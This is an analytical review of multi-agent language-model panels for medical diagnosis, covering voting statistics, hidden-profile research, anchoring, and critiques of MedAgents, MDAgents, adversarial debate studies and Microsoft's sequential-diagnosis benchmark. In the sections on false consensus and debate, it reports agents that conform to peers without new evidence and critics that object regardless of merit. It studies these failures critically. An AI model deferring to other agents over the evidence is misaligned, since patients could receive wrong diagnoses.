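# Multi-round discussion among language-model specialists in medical diagnosis: effects on accuracy and the problem of anchoring

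## How a panel of language-model specialists reaches a diagnosis

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever passage it receives, and the better ones can answer medical questions. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which several copies of a model act as doctors from different specialties, discuss a patient in writing, and return a single diagnosis. Each copy, together with the instructions that assign its role, is called an agent, and the group is called a panel. The design comes from multidisciplinary hospital meetings, where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and others discuss a case before anyone settles on a treatment.

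*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) maps 557 studies of medical agent systems, including panels, and finds that most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations and old records. Prospective tests in working clinics are scarce. Most of what is known about panels therefore comes from written cases with a known answer. On those cases, a panel should be compared with the same model answering alone (the single-model baseline), because a panel costs many times more to run and the expense is justified only if discussion improves on that baseline.

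### From the case file to the answer

Most panels follow some version of a sequence that *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) set out for examination questions. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to long published hospital cases.

A language model first reads the case and picks one to five specialties. Each agent gets a role prompt for one specialty, such as "you are a neurologist", then reads the case and writes its opinion without seeing the others'. Another call to the model merges these opinions into a shared report, which the agents discuss in rounds. In each round, every agent reads the report and either votes yes or votes no with a criticism and a proposed change. A moderator checks the objections against the case and either rewrites the report or records that it needs no substantive change. From the second round on, the agents also see the previous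 round's reviews and the moderator's ruling.

The discussion stops when every agent votes yes, when the moderator finds nothing to change, when a rewritten report is identical to an earlier one, or after five rounds. In a last call, the model receives the case, the original opinions, the final report and all the reviews, and writes the diagnosis. The agent that merges opinions and issues the answer is called the synthesiser, or chair; this design splits that role across several calls. With five specialties, the procedure takes at least 13 calls to the model and can take 38, compared with one for the baseline.

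Other designs change how the agents communicate and how the final answer is decided. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared six of them in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. In one, general doctors with no specialties debate until a supervisor judges that they agree. In another, which has no chair, each agent reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a vote weighted by stated confidence determines the final answer. *MDAgents* (2024) sends easy questions to a single agent, and in its group mode an agent can choose a colleague to talk to. The prompt tells it to deliver its opinion "in a way to convince other expert with a short reason", which asks for persuasion without telling either agent to recheck the patient's findings.

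The specialists are usually the same model given different role prompts. Zhu and colleagues used one model for every role in each panel, including the chair. Bokov and colleagues did the same when they compared eight models on 190 cases, but for a separate set of 110 cases they had three models from different developers draft the opinions. A role prompt adds no training, so the "cardiologist" learned from the same text as the "neurologist" and has the same gaps in its knowledge. The prompt can, however, change what the model attends to. Tang and colleagues argue that role-playing brings out medical knowledge that the model already has but that a plain question does not elicit.

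*Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) tested whether giving a model a medical role improves its accuracy. It used seven doctor prompts, from medical student to expert doctor and surgeon, on six models and three sets of medical questions. In most comparisons the prompts made no significant difference to accuracy, and the "expert" did no better than the "student". The experiment tried only one role at a time, so it doesn't show whether a mixture of roles covers more than any single one.

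### What a vote can add

If five agents each reach the right diagnosis 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three (30.9%), four (36.0%) or all five (16.8%) are right. The improvement comes from the vote alone, since no agent has learned anything from another.

If all five agents are wrong on exactly the same patients, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as any one of them. Most groups will fall somewhere in between. Suppose every agent gets the same one case in five wrong, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the remaining cases, independently of the others. Each agent alone still scores 70%. The vote of five scores 79%, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 80%.

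*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the usual formula for this loss. If the votes of any two of N voters correlate at ρ, the group's vote count is only as steady as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, five voters are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

In a method known as self-consistency, one model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. According to the same work, the vote converges on the answer the model tends to give most often. If the model names the same wrong disease in 60% of its attempts at a case, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to win. A correct answer that appears in 40% of attempts can still win if the other 60% are spread over many different errors. Voting should therefore work better for open-ended diagnosis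 than for four-option exam questions, provided wrong diagnoses are spread out in this way.

Different language models seem to make many of the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label how pairs of sentences relate and compared them with a simulation of nine independent voters who had the same individual error patterns. The real panel was worth about two independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows in a formal model that when errors fall on the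 same cases, even a very large committee still makes some errors. None of these studies is medical, but the first two pooled different models, and the errors of a diagnostic panel that uses one model for every specialist probably overlap even more.

A panel can get any benefit of voting before its agents read one another's opinions. If it then beats a single answer, the reason may be the extra attempts, the longer prompts or the chair's final rewriting, a criticism Bokov and colleagues make of the medical literature generally. Discussion also removes the independence that voting depends on, because agents who have read one another's opinions no longer make separate errors. Discussion therefore needs to improve the diagnosis in a way that voting cannot.

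### Hidden profiles

Discussion could help by pooling information. If one doctor knows about the patient's travel and another has seen the blood film, together they can reach a diagnosis that neither could reach alone. Psychologists have studied this situation for forty years, with discouraging results.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad; the other two each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read all the points, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Together, the four members still had all the points, and the instructions warned that members might have different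 information. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

Discussion often made members' choices worse. In the version where the handouts favoured candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before talking and 75% did afterwards. Stasser and Titus suggest two reasons. A fact that everyone holds is more likely to come up because more people can mention it, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. A problem is called a hidden profile when the shared facts point to the wrong option and the facts scattered among members point to the right one.

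Later work found the same in medicine. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases and found that facts known to all three came up earlier and more often than facts known to only one. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, showed each member of 24 teams (a resident, an intern and a medical student) a slightly different videotaped interview with an actor playing the patient. The teams gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often when the crucial fact was on only one tape. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues of 65 hidden-profile studies, in which groups whose members held different facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all held the same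 facts.

Groups of language models also often fail to pool information that is split among their members. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models from the period of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on 65 problems of this kind. Groups of agents with split information chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. On a subset of 18 problems, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7%. The same groups scored 92.6% when every agent had to state all its facts in its first message, so the agents could reason well over the facts once they had been shared. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven.

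In the usual medical panel, every agent reads the same case file, so none starts with case facts that the others lack. Stasser and Titus expected discussion in that situation mainly to reassure members that they had missed nothing. But when all the students in their study had read everything, the share who preferred A rose from 67% to 85% after discussion, so people can correct one another's oversights even when they have the same facts. The same could hold for agents. Bokov and colleagues' cases have a median length of about a thousand words, so one agent might miss a laboratory value that another notices.

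Still, much of what those students did amounted to voting. Across all conditions, 47 groups began with one choice more popular than any other, and 43 of them ended with that choice. If discussing shared facts mostly confirms the initial majority, the natural alternative to a panel is a majority vote over sampled model answers, which takes much less computation.

### What hospital meetings change

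Real multidisciplinary meetings change diagnoses. Basta, Baur and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a Benefit of Multidisciplinary Cancer Team Meetings for Patients*, followed 551 patients discussed at 74 meetings at a Dutch clinic for gastrointestinal cancers. The team corrected the referring doctor's diagnosis or staging for 120 patients, about 22%, and wrongly changed it for one. Pathology, imaging or follow-up confirmed the team's diagnosis for 515. Basta, Bolle and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings for Patients with Gastrointestinal Malignancies*, reviewed 16 studies. In four of them, the share of changed diagnoses ranged from 18.4% to 26.9%. The reviewers rated the studies' quality as fair, with a moderate risk of bias.

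Figures from other studies vary. *The effect of multidisciplinary team care on cancer management* describes an American group of patients in which team meetings changed the diagnosis in 23% of bladder cancers and 17% of kidney cancers. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* lists studies in which the rate of changes to the management plan ranged from 1.6% to 42.7%.

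It is hard to say how much of this comes from the discussion. At the Dutch clinic, a specialised radiologist re-read the scans before the meeting, the clinic ordered new imaging if it was missing or out of date, and the treating physician had seen the patient that same morning. Basta and colleagues note that in earlier American studies, most of the changed diagnoses followed from re-reading scans and tissue samples or from new tests. The Dutch teams spent about five and a half minutes on each new patient, and longer discussions were no more accurate. Patients whose treating physician presented their case were 20% more likely to get a correct diagnosis. The study had no control group, because such meetings are compulsory in the Netherlands and many other countries.

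The members of a hospital team hold different information, and they gather more as they work toward a diagnosis, for example by taking a second look at a scan. A panel of agents that all read the same case file imitates the team's discussion but does not gather new information.

### Anchoring, with numbers

In practice, evidence arrives in pieces, though the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. A doctor begins with the initial presentation (the complaint, a short history and the first findings) and learns the rest over hours or weeks. Anchoring means giving that first impression more weight than the later evidence allows. A small calculation makes this definition precise.

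Suppose a patient's presentation makes disease A 80% likely and disease B 20% likely, so the odds of B to A are 1:4. A test then gives a result that is 12 times as likely in patients with B as in patients with A. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds by 12, giving 12:4. B is now 75% likely, so the panel should switch its diagnosis from A to B.

If a panel discusses the result but gives it only the square root of its proper weight, the factor of 12 shrinks to about 3.5. The odds on B become 3.5 to 4, and the probability of B rises from 20% to 46%. That shift is large enough that a transcript of the discussion would look quite responsive, but the panel stays with A. A result has to favour B by a factor of 16 before this panel changes its answer, when a factor of 4 should be enough.

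A second, independent result of the same strength would bring the anchored panel to 75%, the probability it should have reached after the first result. A panel that updated correctly would be at 97% by then. So anchoring sometimes only delays the right answer, and a study that scores only the final diagnosis will miss the delay.

Sticking with the first diagnosis can also be correct. If the test result had been only three times as likely under B as under A, correct updating would have put B at 43%, and A would still have been the more likely diagnosis. Counting how often panels keep their first answer can't distinguish this justified stability from anchoring unless the strength of the later evidence is also known.

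An agent can also anchor on its own first answer, which usually stays in the text it reads in later rounds. This is a different fault from anchoring on the initial presentation, though the two can look the same. To tell them apart, a researcher can give the complete file, with the facts in the order they arrived, to a fresh agent that has not yet committed to a diagnosis. If the fresh agent also settles on A, the initial presentation is leading agents to that diagnosis. If it moves to B, the original agent was anchored on its own answer.

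### Three other ways to go wrong

Premature closure means ending the search before testing the alternatives. The panel with diagnosis A at 80% stops there and never orders the test that would have favoured B. It may have correctly weighed everything it saw, whereas an anchored panel sees the result favouring B and discounts it.

A model conforms when it changes its answer to match its colleagues' answers without any new finding or argument. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the weaker models made statements such as "I agree—let's choose East Town" before the decisive facts had come up.

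False consensus is agreement that rests on repetition, deference or a head count, without separate checks of the evidence. Conformity can produce it, but five copies of a model can also misread the same finding in the same way on their first attempt, without influencing one another. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* recounts that people in hidden-profile discussions mention and repeat shared arguments more than unshared ones, and its title refers to the failure to control for this repetition. Zhu and colleagues audited the logs of working panels and found that agents restated their first views in nearly every case where they might have gone back to the source.

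The earlier numbers show how this contributes to anchoring. Suppose the two diseases start out equally likely, the presentation favours A by 4 to 1, and three agents read it and all choose A. If one of them treats the other two opinions as new evidence, it multiplies 4 by 4 by 4 and arrives at 64 to 1, though the panel has seen only one presentation. The test result that should have put B at 75% then puts it at only 16%, even if the agent's arithmetic on the test is correct.

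### Static and staged cases

Whether an experiment can detect any of this depends on how the panel receives information about the patient. In a static case, the panel receives everything at the start. In a staged case, it receives findings over time, either on a fixed timetable or only when it asks for them.

In a static case, the agents receive the complaint and the decisive test result in the same passage, so they form no first impression before seeing the evidence against it. If the panel gives the wrong diagnosis, the cause could be anchoring, ignorance or a misread number, and the record will not show which. Agents can still stick to their first answers on static cases, but they formed those answers with all the facts available.

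When a case is presented in stages, the researcher can record the differential diagnosis, meaning the ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings, before and after each new fact. The researcher can also present the same facts all at once. This should lead to the same diagnosis, because correct updating does not depend on the order in which facts arrive. If the diagnosis is right when the facts are presented together but wrong when they are presented in stages, the staging caused the error.

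Most standard benchmarks are static. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their audit, since examination-style questions leave out evolving test results. *STAGE-Med* (2026) argues that existing panels suffer from early evidence bias and settle on a diagnosis too soon. In its system, agents explore a set of permitted diagnostic actions.

*MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a panel that works on staged cases, in which a simulated patient reveals symptoms turn by turn in answer to questions. For the first nine turns, one agent asks broad questions, guided by a second agent that lists what information is still missing. The current hypotheses shape the questions only from the tenth turn, so an early guess has less influence on what the panel finds out. Each specialist names its top three diagnoses with a confidence score, and a selector acting as a senior physician weights the specialists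 by their relevance to the case instead of counting votes.

Cases that reveal findings only on request test both whether a panel asks for the right finding and whether it weighs that finding properly. A panel that never orders the relevant test has stopped investigating early, and its final answer doesn't show how it would have weighed the result. A fixed timetable gives every panel the result at the same point, so it tests only how well they weigh it.

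## The first panels: examination questions, rare diseases and cases doctors got wrong

Nearly all the studies that made the case for panels used static cases, so they offer little evidence on how agents treat findings that arrive late. They do test the more basic claim that a panel beats the same model answering alone. The best known appeared between 2023 and early 2025 and used versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Developers still copy the designs of these panels and compare new panels against them.

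### Examination questions

MedAgents puts every question, however simple, through the same discussion. *MDAgents* adds a triage step first. A moderator agent, playing a general practitioner, classifies each question as low, moderate or high complexity, and a recruiter agent then chooses the agents to answer it.

A low-complexity question, such as one about a common acute illness, goes to a single primary-care agent, which answers without discussion. A moderate question goes to a team of specialists who talk in rounds. In each round, the agents choose whether to take part, and the system compares their opinions. If they disagree, a moderator reads the exchange and writes feedback for each agent. A high-complexity question, such as one about a patient with several chronic conditions, goes to a chain of teams. An initial assessment team writes a report, diagnostic teams add theirs, and a final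 review team draws on all of them. For moderate and high-complexity questions, a last agent turns the transcript or reports into an answer. It can do this several times at different randomness settings and pool the results, which is a form of voting.

The developers took 50 questions from each of ten medical question sets and repeated the experiment with three random seeds, using GPT-4 for every set except one based on video. MDAgents came first on seven of the ten. The table gives the percentage accuracy of MDAgents and four rivals on the six text-only sets. The fourth column gives results for a method in which agents with different roles vote without talking to one another.

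| Question set | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, majority vote over samples | Vote among agents, no discussion | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (exam questions) | 75.0 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 79.1 | 88.7 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 61.5 | 58.7 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| DDXPlus (patient vignettes) | 70.3 | 52.1 | 67.8 | 62.8 | 77.9 |
| SymCat (synthetic patients) | 88.7 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 93.1 |
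| JAMA (difficult published cases) | 62.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| MedBullets (exam questions) | 67.0 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 77.0 | 80.8 |

MDAgents has the highest score in every row of the table, although a method not shown there did better on PubMedQA and JAMA. MedAgents averages 74.1% over the six sets, which is above the plain prompt (70.8%) but below agents that voted without discussion (75.4%). Across all ten sets, voting without discussion beat MedAgents on seven.

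The developers report that group methods beat single-agent methods on six of the ten sets. On four of those six, the winning group method was a vote. A method with discussion won only on PubMedQA and, by one point, on MedBullets.

Fifty questions is also a small sample. Each question is worth two points, and for a system whose true accuracy is 80%, the random choice of questions typically shifts the score by five or six points. On the seven sets it won, MDAgents led its nearest rival by 1.2 to 5.2 points, or at most three questions. Some of the rivals' scores also look unreliable. On DDXPlus, GPT-4 scored 72.7% with step-by-step reasoning but 52.1% with a majority vote over samples of such reasoning. A majority vote usually scores about as well as a single answer or better, so a fall of 20 points suggests that something was wrong with that baseline.

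Another experiment gives a better idea of where the gain came from. The developers sent every text question down a single route, whatever its difficulty. The lone agent scored 64.2%, the discussing team 71.6% and the chain of teams 65.8%. When the moderator was free to choose the route, accuracy was 81.2%. The discussing team beat the lone agent by about seven points, but the lone agent was a weak baseline, since GPT-4 with a plain prompt averaged 70.8% on the six text sets in the table. The chain of teams took 226 seconds per question, against 15 for the lone agent, and was hardly more accurate.

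Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from matching the route to the question, which depends on the moderator judging difficulty well. To test the moderator's judgment, the developers had the system solve 25 MedQA questions ten times on each route. The moderator picked the most accurate route about 81% of the time. That is encouraging, but 25 exam questions are weak evidence for a claim about medical triage.

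Feedback from the moderator alone raised average accuracy further, from 71.8% to 77.6%. Looking up medical texts alone raised it to 75.2%, and the two together raised it to 80.3%. The abstract reports the combined gain as 11.8%, which is a relative figure; the absolute gain is 8.5 percentage points. The gain from looking up texts comes from new information, not from discussion. Accuracy peaked with three agents.

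The agents' opinions also converged over the rounds on every type of question. *MDAgents* presents this as a sign that the agents integrate information. Conformity would produce the same trend, so convergence is evidence that discussion helps only if accuracy rises too.

In these tests, MedAgents used about 20 model calls per question, MDAgents used about nine, and majority voting over samples used six. Later studies compared methods given the same amount of computation.

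### The same two panels on clinical cases

*Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning* (2026) later tested both systems on 200 real cases from hospital team meetings, with clinicians checking the diagnoses. MDAgents was right in 174 cases, using about seven model calls per case, and MedAgents in 166, using about seventeen. The paper's own system, which consults only a few expert agents per case, was right in 183, using about five.

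All three ran on the same underlying model, so the ranking reflects the design, and the designs with more consultation did worse. But the comparison included only panels, so it doesn't show whether the model would have reached 183, or 170, working alone. The case files also kept the evidence, the specialists' input and the team's discussion in the order they had arrived. If the agents could read what the human specialists had contributed, part of the work had already been done for them.

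*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) includes single models in its ranking. On a set of cases called PMC-OA, MedAgents diagnosed 81.8% correctly, with an uncertainty interval from 78.9 to 84.6. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, scored 84.2% alone, with an interval from 81.1 to 86.9. The intervals overlap, so the panel was not necessarily worse. The ranking is also a poor test of discussion itself, because its systems are built on many different models. But it does show that by 2025, one call to an ordinary commercial model could match the accuracy of the best-known medical panel.

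### Rare diseases

Examination questions offer a short list of answers. In *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, in which the system has to name the disease itself for 302 patients with rare diseases. The cases come from published clinical reports and cover 33 disease categories from Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases.

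Their system, Multi-Agent Conversation, has doctor agents discuss the case while a supervisor agent coordinates them. The researchers ran it in two versions. In the first consultation, the system receives the patient's details, history, physical examination and initial test results, and in the follow-up consultation it receives the complete information.

*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that at the first consultation the panel's most likely diagnosis was correct in 34.11% of cases, compared with 19.65% for GPT-4 alone and 16.23% for the older GPT-3.5. With the complete file, the panel was correct in more than half of cases. It again beat the single models, and it was also better at suggesting which tests to order.

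This was the strongest early result for discussion. A gain of 14 points on 302 cases is too large to attribute to chance, and in open-ended diagnosis one agent may list the right answer when another misses it. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, reused the cases and notes that Chen and colleagues' panel outperformed both step-by-step reasoning and self-consistency. The panel therefore did better than asking GPT-4 several times, at least with however many samples the self-consistency baseline used.

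A panel with 34% accuracy is still wrong about two patients in three, at the point where a doctor would be deciding which tests to order. The rise in accuracy between the two consultations also can't be used to assess anchoring, because the totals don't show whether the answer to each case changed.

The panel worked best with four doctor agents and a supervisor, while MDAgents had worked best with three agents. Both numbers are small, as one would expect when the agents' errors overlap.

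### Cases that doctors had got wrong

Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed anchoring directly in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*. They searched the medical literature for case reports of misdiagnoses attributed to cognitive bias, found 37 that met their criteria and used 15. They added one unpublished case from a critical-care doctor's experience because the model might have seen the published ones in training. In one of the reports, doctors diagnosed heart failure in an older woman with breathlessness and a cough. She actually had tuberculosis, and the infliximab she was taking for rheumatoid arthritis raises the risk of that disease.

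The researchers cut each file off at the point where the human team had made its mistake, leaving out all later tests, and replaced images with written descriptions. Agents running on GPT-4 Turbo then discussed the case. Junior Resident I, which the researchers had prompted to make swift assumptions but be open to feedback, gave the initial diagnosis. Junior Resident II was the devil's advocate, assigned to find inconsistencies in that diagnosis and argue for alternatives. A recorder summarised the exchange.

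These three agents made up the smallest team. A second team added a specialist in the relevant field. A third replaced the specialist with a senior doctor, who was told to point out cognitive biases and keep the others from settling on a diagnosis too early. The researchers also tried five or more agents, but the fifth did not contribute usefully however they prompted it.

Each team went through the 16 cases five times, for 80 runs per team. The initial diagnosis was wrong in every run. After discussion, the smallest team was right in 51 of 80 runs (64%), the team with a specialist in 55 (69%) and the team with a senior doctor in 61 (76%). Three doctors with at least five years' experience read the same files. Their leading diagnosis was right in 13 of 48 attempts, or 23 if their other suggestions are counted.

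Several features of the study's design inflate the improvement from 0% to 76%, so it overstates how much discussion reduces anchoring. Ke and colleagues conclude from this improvement that discussion can correct misconceptions even when the early findings mislead.

The initial diagnosis came from an agent instructed to be hasty, so it is not a single-model baseline, and the study has no condition in which GPT-4 Turbo simply reads the case and answers. On the same files, the doctors' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time. The scoring also changed after discussion. The agent had one guess beforehand, but afterwards it named its most probable diagnosis and an alternative, with credit for either. In a case of thiamine deficiency, which the agent first took for diabetic ketoacidosis, the correct diagnosis came top in three of the five runs and second in the other two. The P value of 0.002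 for the comparison with the doctors assumes that the 80 runs are independent, but they are five runs each of only 16 cases.

The largest problem is that Ke and colleagues chose the cases because the first diagnosis had been wrong. If the obvious reading of every case is a mistake, an agent that challenges it always pushes the panel in the right direction. Revising can help but can't do harm, because there is no correct first answer to lose, so even a panel that always abandoned its first diagnosis would do well in this study.

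Among ordinary patients, many first diagnoses are already correct. Suppose that doctors' first diagnoses are right for 80 patients in 100, and that a panel corrects 76% of the other 20, the rate Ke and colleagues' best team achieved. That is about 15 more correct diagnoses. If the panel also changes one in five of the correct diagnoses to wrong ones, it loses 16, and the patients as a group are slightly worse off. If first diagnoses were right 90% of the time, the panel would break even if it changed about one correct diagnosis in twelve to a wrong one. The study gives an estimate, probably a generous one, of how often the panel corrects a wrong diagnosis, but it contains no information about how often the panel would change a correct one.

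In the pneumothorax case, a young woman had sudden, sharp, left-sided chest pain, and her file said the chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality. The agents first diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. After discussion, the team with the senior doctor correctly diagnosed a collapsed lung in all five runs, which her doctors had missed on the X-ray. The agents could not see the image and decided from her symptoms that the written finding was probably mistaken. This is impressive, but the case was picked because the finding was mistaken. For most patients whose X-ray report is clear, the report is right, and the same reasoning would lead a panel away from the correct diagnosis.

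The design also doesn't test anchoring as defined earlier, because the agents receive no new findings after their first diagnosis. The study measures the benefit of reconsidering the same facts, and a fresh agent with a neutral prompt might have reached the revised diagnosis on its first attempt. More narrowly, the study shows that GPT-4 agents readily drop a first diagnosis when another agent has the job of attacking it. On these cases, an agent that named specific biases may also have helped a little more than one that supplied specialist knowledge.

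### When the critic is wrong

Almasoud's study shows what the missing half of the experiment can look like. It used the first-consultation versions of Chen and colleagues' 302 rare-disease cases. Nobody had selected these for a wrong first diagnosis, so correct answers could be lost as well as gained. The model was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, and it played every role in four arrangements:

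- A single agent read the case and named one disease.
- In the hierarchical arrangement, a resident listed three diagnoses, a senior resident cut the list to two, and an attending physician chose between them.
- In the collaborative arrangement, a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist wrote independent opinions, and a chairman merged them.
- In the adversarial arrangement, a proposer named a disease, a critic looked for contradictions, the proposer defended its diagnosis, and a judge decided.

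The single agent scored 48.5%, the hierarchy 50.0%, the collaborative group 49.8% and the adversarial debate 27.3%. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, giving full credit for the right disease and half credit for a closely related one, such as "muscular dystrophy" when the answer was Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

The hierarchy's gain of 1.5 points amounts to four or five cases out of 302, and Almasoud accepts that so small a benefit may not justify the extra computation in general screening. The adversarial result is more striking, because debate lowered the model's score by more than two-fifths from what it achieved alone.

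The correct disease came up in 44.0% of the debate transcripts. Because the final score of 27.3% includes half credits, the judge must have chosen a different diagnosis in at least 50 cases where the right one had been mentioned. Almasoud found that this happened in two ways. The critic was instructed to find contradictory evidence however strong the proposal was, so it raised plausible objections to correct diagnoses, and the judge accepted them. When the proposal was wrong and the critic had found the right disease, the proposer's defence often persuaded the judge to keep the wrong one.

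So the same procedure made agents change correct first answers and keep incorrect ones. Scores fell most on the easiest cases. On allergic diseases, the single agent scored a perfect 10 and the debate scored 4. On childhood rheumatic diseases, the score fell from 10 to 5.

In Ke and colleagues' conversation, the first agent was told to welcome criticism and a senior doctor steered the exchange. Almasoud's proposer had to defend itself, and the debate had no senior doctor. Almasoud's result therefore doesn't show that Ke and colleagues' panel would have done equally badly on ordinary cases. But both designs include an agent whose job is to object regardless of the merits. This approach beat a single agent in Ke and colleagues' study, which used only cases where objecting was right, and did worse than a single agent in Almasoud's, which used a mixture. Later designs try to make dissent depend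 on the evidence, so that a critic can also report that it found nothing wrong.

The study tests little discussion. The three specialists in the collaborative arrangement never read one another's opinions, and the hierarchy is a sequence of filters. Only the adversarial debate has any back-and-forth, and it is limited to a single exchange. The study shows that extra opinions add little with GPT-5.1 and that one kind of debate is harmful. It doesn't show that the supervised conversation of Chen and colleagues would have failed, because none of the four arrangements reproduces it.

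Almasoud also breaks the scores down by disease category and suggests choosing the arrangement to suit the case, because the collaborative group scored 5.0 out of 10 on respiratory diseases, against 1.4 for the single agent. But the 302 cases are spread over 33 categories, about nine in each, so a difference like that could come from two or three patients. With so many categories, some large gaps will appear by chance.

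### Gains over an old model

Chen and colleagues' panel improved on GPT-4 by 14 points. On the same 302 cases, with a model about two generations newer, the best of Almasoud's arrangements improved on the single agent by 1.5 points. GPT-5.1 alone scored 48.5%, against 34.1% for the GPT-4 panel. Half credits account for some of that difference, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. If most of the difference is real, a hospital that wanted better first diagnoses would have gained more from changing the model than from adding four agents to the old one.

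An old baseline makes a gain look larger partly because a weak model leaves more mistakes to fix. Comparing the share of errors removed allows for this effect. Chen and colleagues' panel removed 18% of GPT-4's errors, while Almasoud's hierarchy recovered about 3% of the credit that GPT-5.1 had lost. If room for improvement were the whole explanation, those shares should be similar. The different designs may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that newer models do more to list alternatives, check them against the findings and revise before they answer, so a panel repeats steps that the single model has already taken.

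*MeDxAgent*, the 2026 system whose agents question a simulated patient turn by turn, makes it easier to compare models because its developers ran one design on several of them. With GPT-4o it reached 57.4%, compared with 47.1% for the baseline, a gain of 10.3 points. With the newer Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 it still beat the baseline, but by less. The developers suggest that GPT-4o had more room to improve because it started further below the ceiling they had estimated for it.

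Even against GPT-4o, more than half of the 10.3-point gain came from better questioning, which a single agent could do. Prompting the questioning agent to ask for the patient's basic details first, and telling it how many turns it had left, added 4.6 points. Letting the current hypotheses guide the questions from the tenth turn added about one point. The specialist panel and its supporting agents added the remaining 4.6.

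Accuracy depended heavily on the timing of that middle step. When the hypotheses began to guide the questions at the second turn, accuracy fell to 34.7%, more than 12 points below the baseline. Letting an early guess guide the questions can evidently lower accuracy by more than a panel raises it.

A fair test of a panel today would use a recent model, give the single agent the same prompt improvements, and include cases where the first answer is right. It would also vary the models within the panel, since GPT-4 or a close variant filled every role in the early studies. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Multi-Agent Conversation with three doctor agents running on models from different companies: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They compared this mixed panel with single models and with panels from one company,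 which separates the effect of discussion from the effect of combining models with different training.

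## Microsoft's five-role panel on cases revealed step by step

The early panels mostly received the whole case file before their agents began to talk. In 2025, a team at Microsoft built a test in which the diagnostician has to ask for nearly every fact, along with a panel designed to take it. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* introduced the panel as MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which many reports now shorten to DxO. *Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026, and the press coverage led with the finding that DxO diagnosed difficult cases more than twice as accurately as doctors. Comparing DxO with the same language model without the panel is a better way to judge what the panel adds.

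### Evidence on request

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from the journal's clinicopathological conferences, in which doctors reason through a difficult real case and then learn the answer. The team turned each one into a case revealed in stages.

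The diagnostician, which can be a program or a human doctor, starts with a two- or three-sentence description of the patient. One example is a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his chest images and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. At each turn the diagnostician can ask questions, order tests or end the case by giving a final diagnosis.

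A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full file and answers these requests. It gives a result only if the diagnostician orders that particular test, and it refuses vague requests and requests for interpretations or hints. If the diagnostician orders a test that the patient's real doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented. An earlier version replied "Not Available", which let the diagnostician infer that the request was off track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as possibly problematic, but decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

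A third model, the judge, scores the final answer against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be much the same. Doctors checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

The benchmark also totals the cost of each case. A visit costs $300 however many questions the diagnostician asks in a row, and each test has a price based on a large American health system's 2023 price list. A diagnostician that asks more questions before ordering scans will therefore usually spend less.

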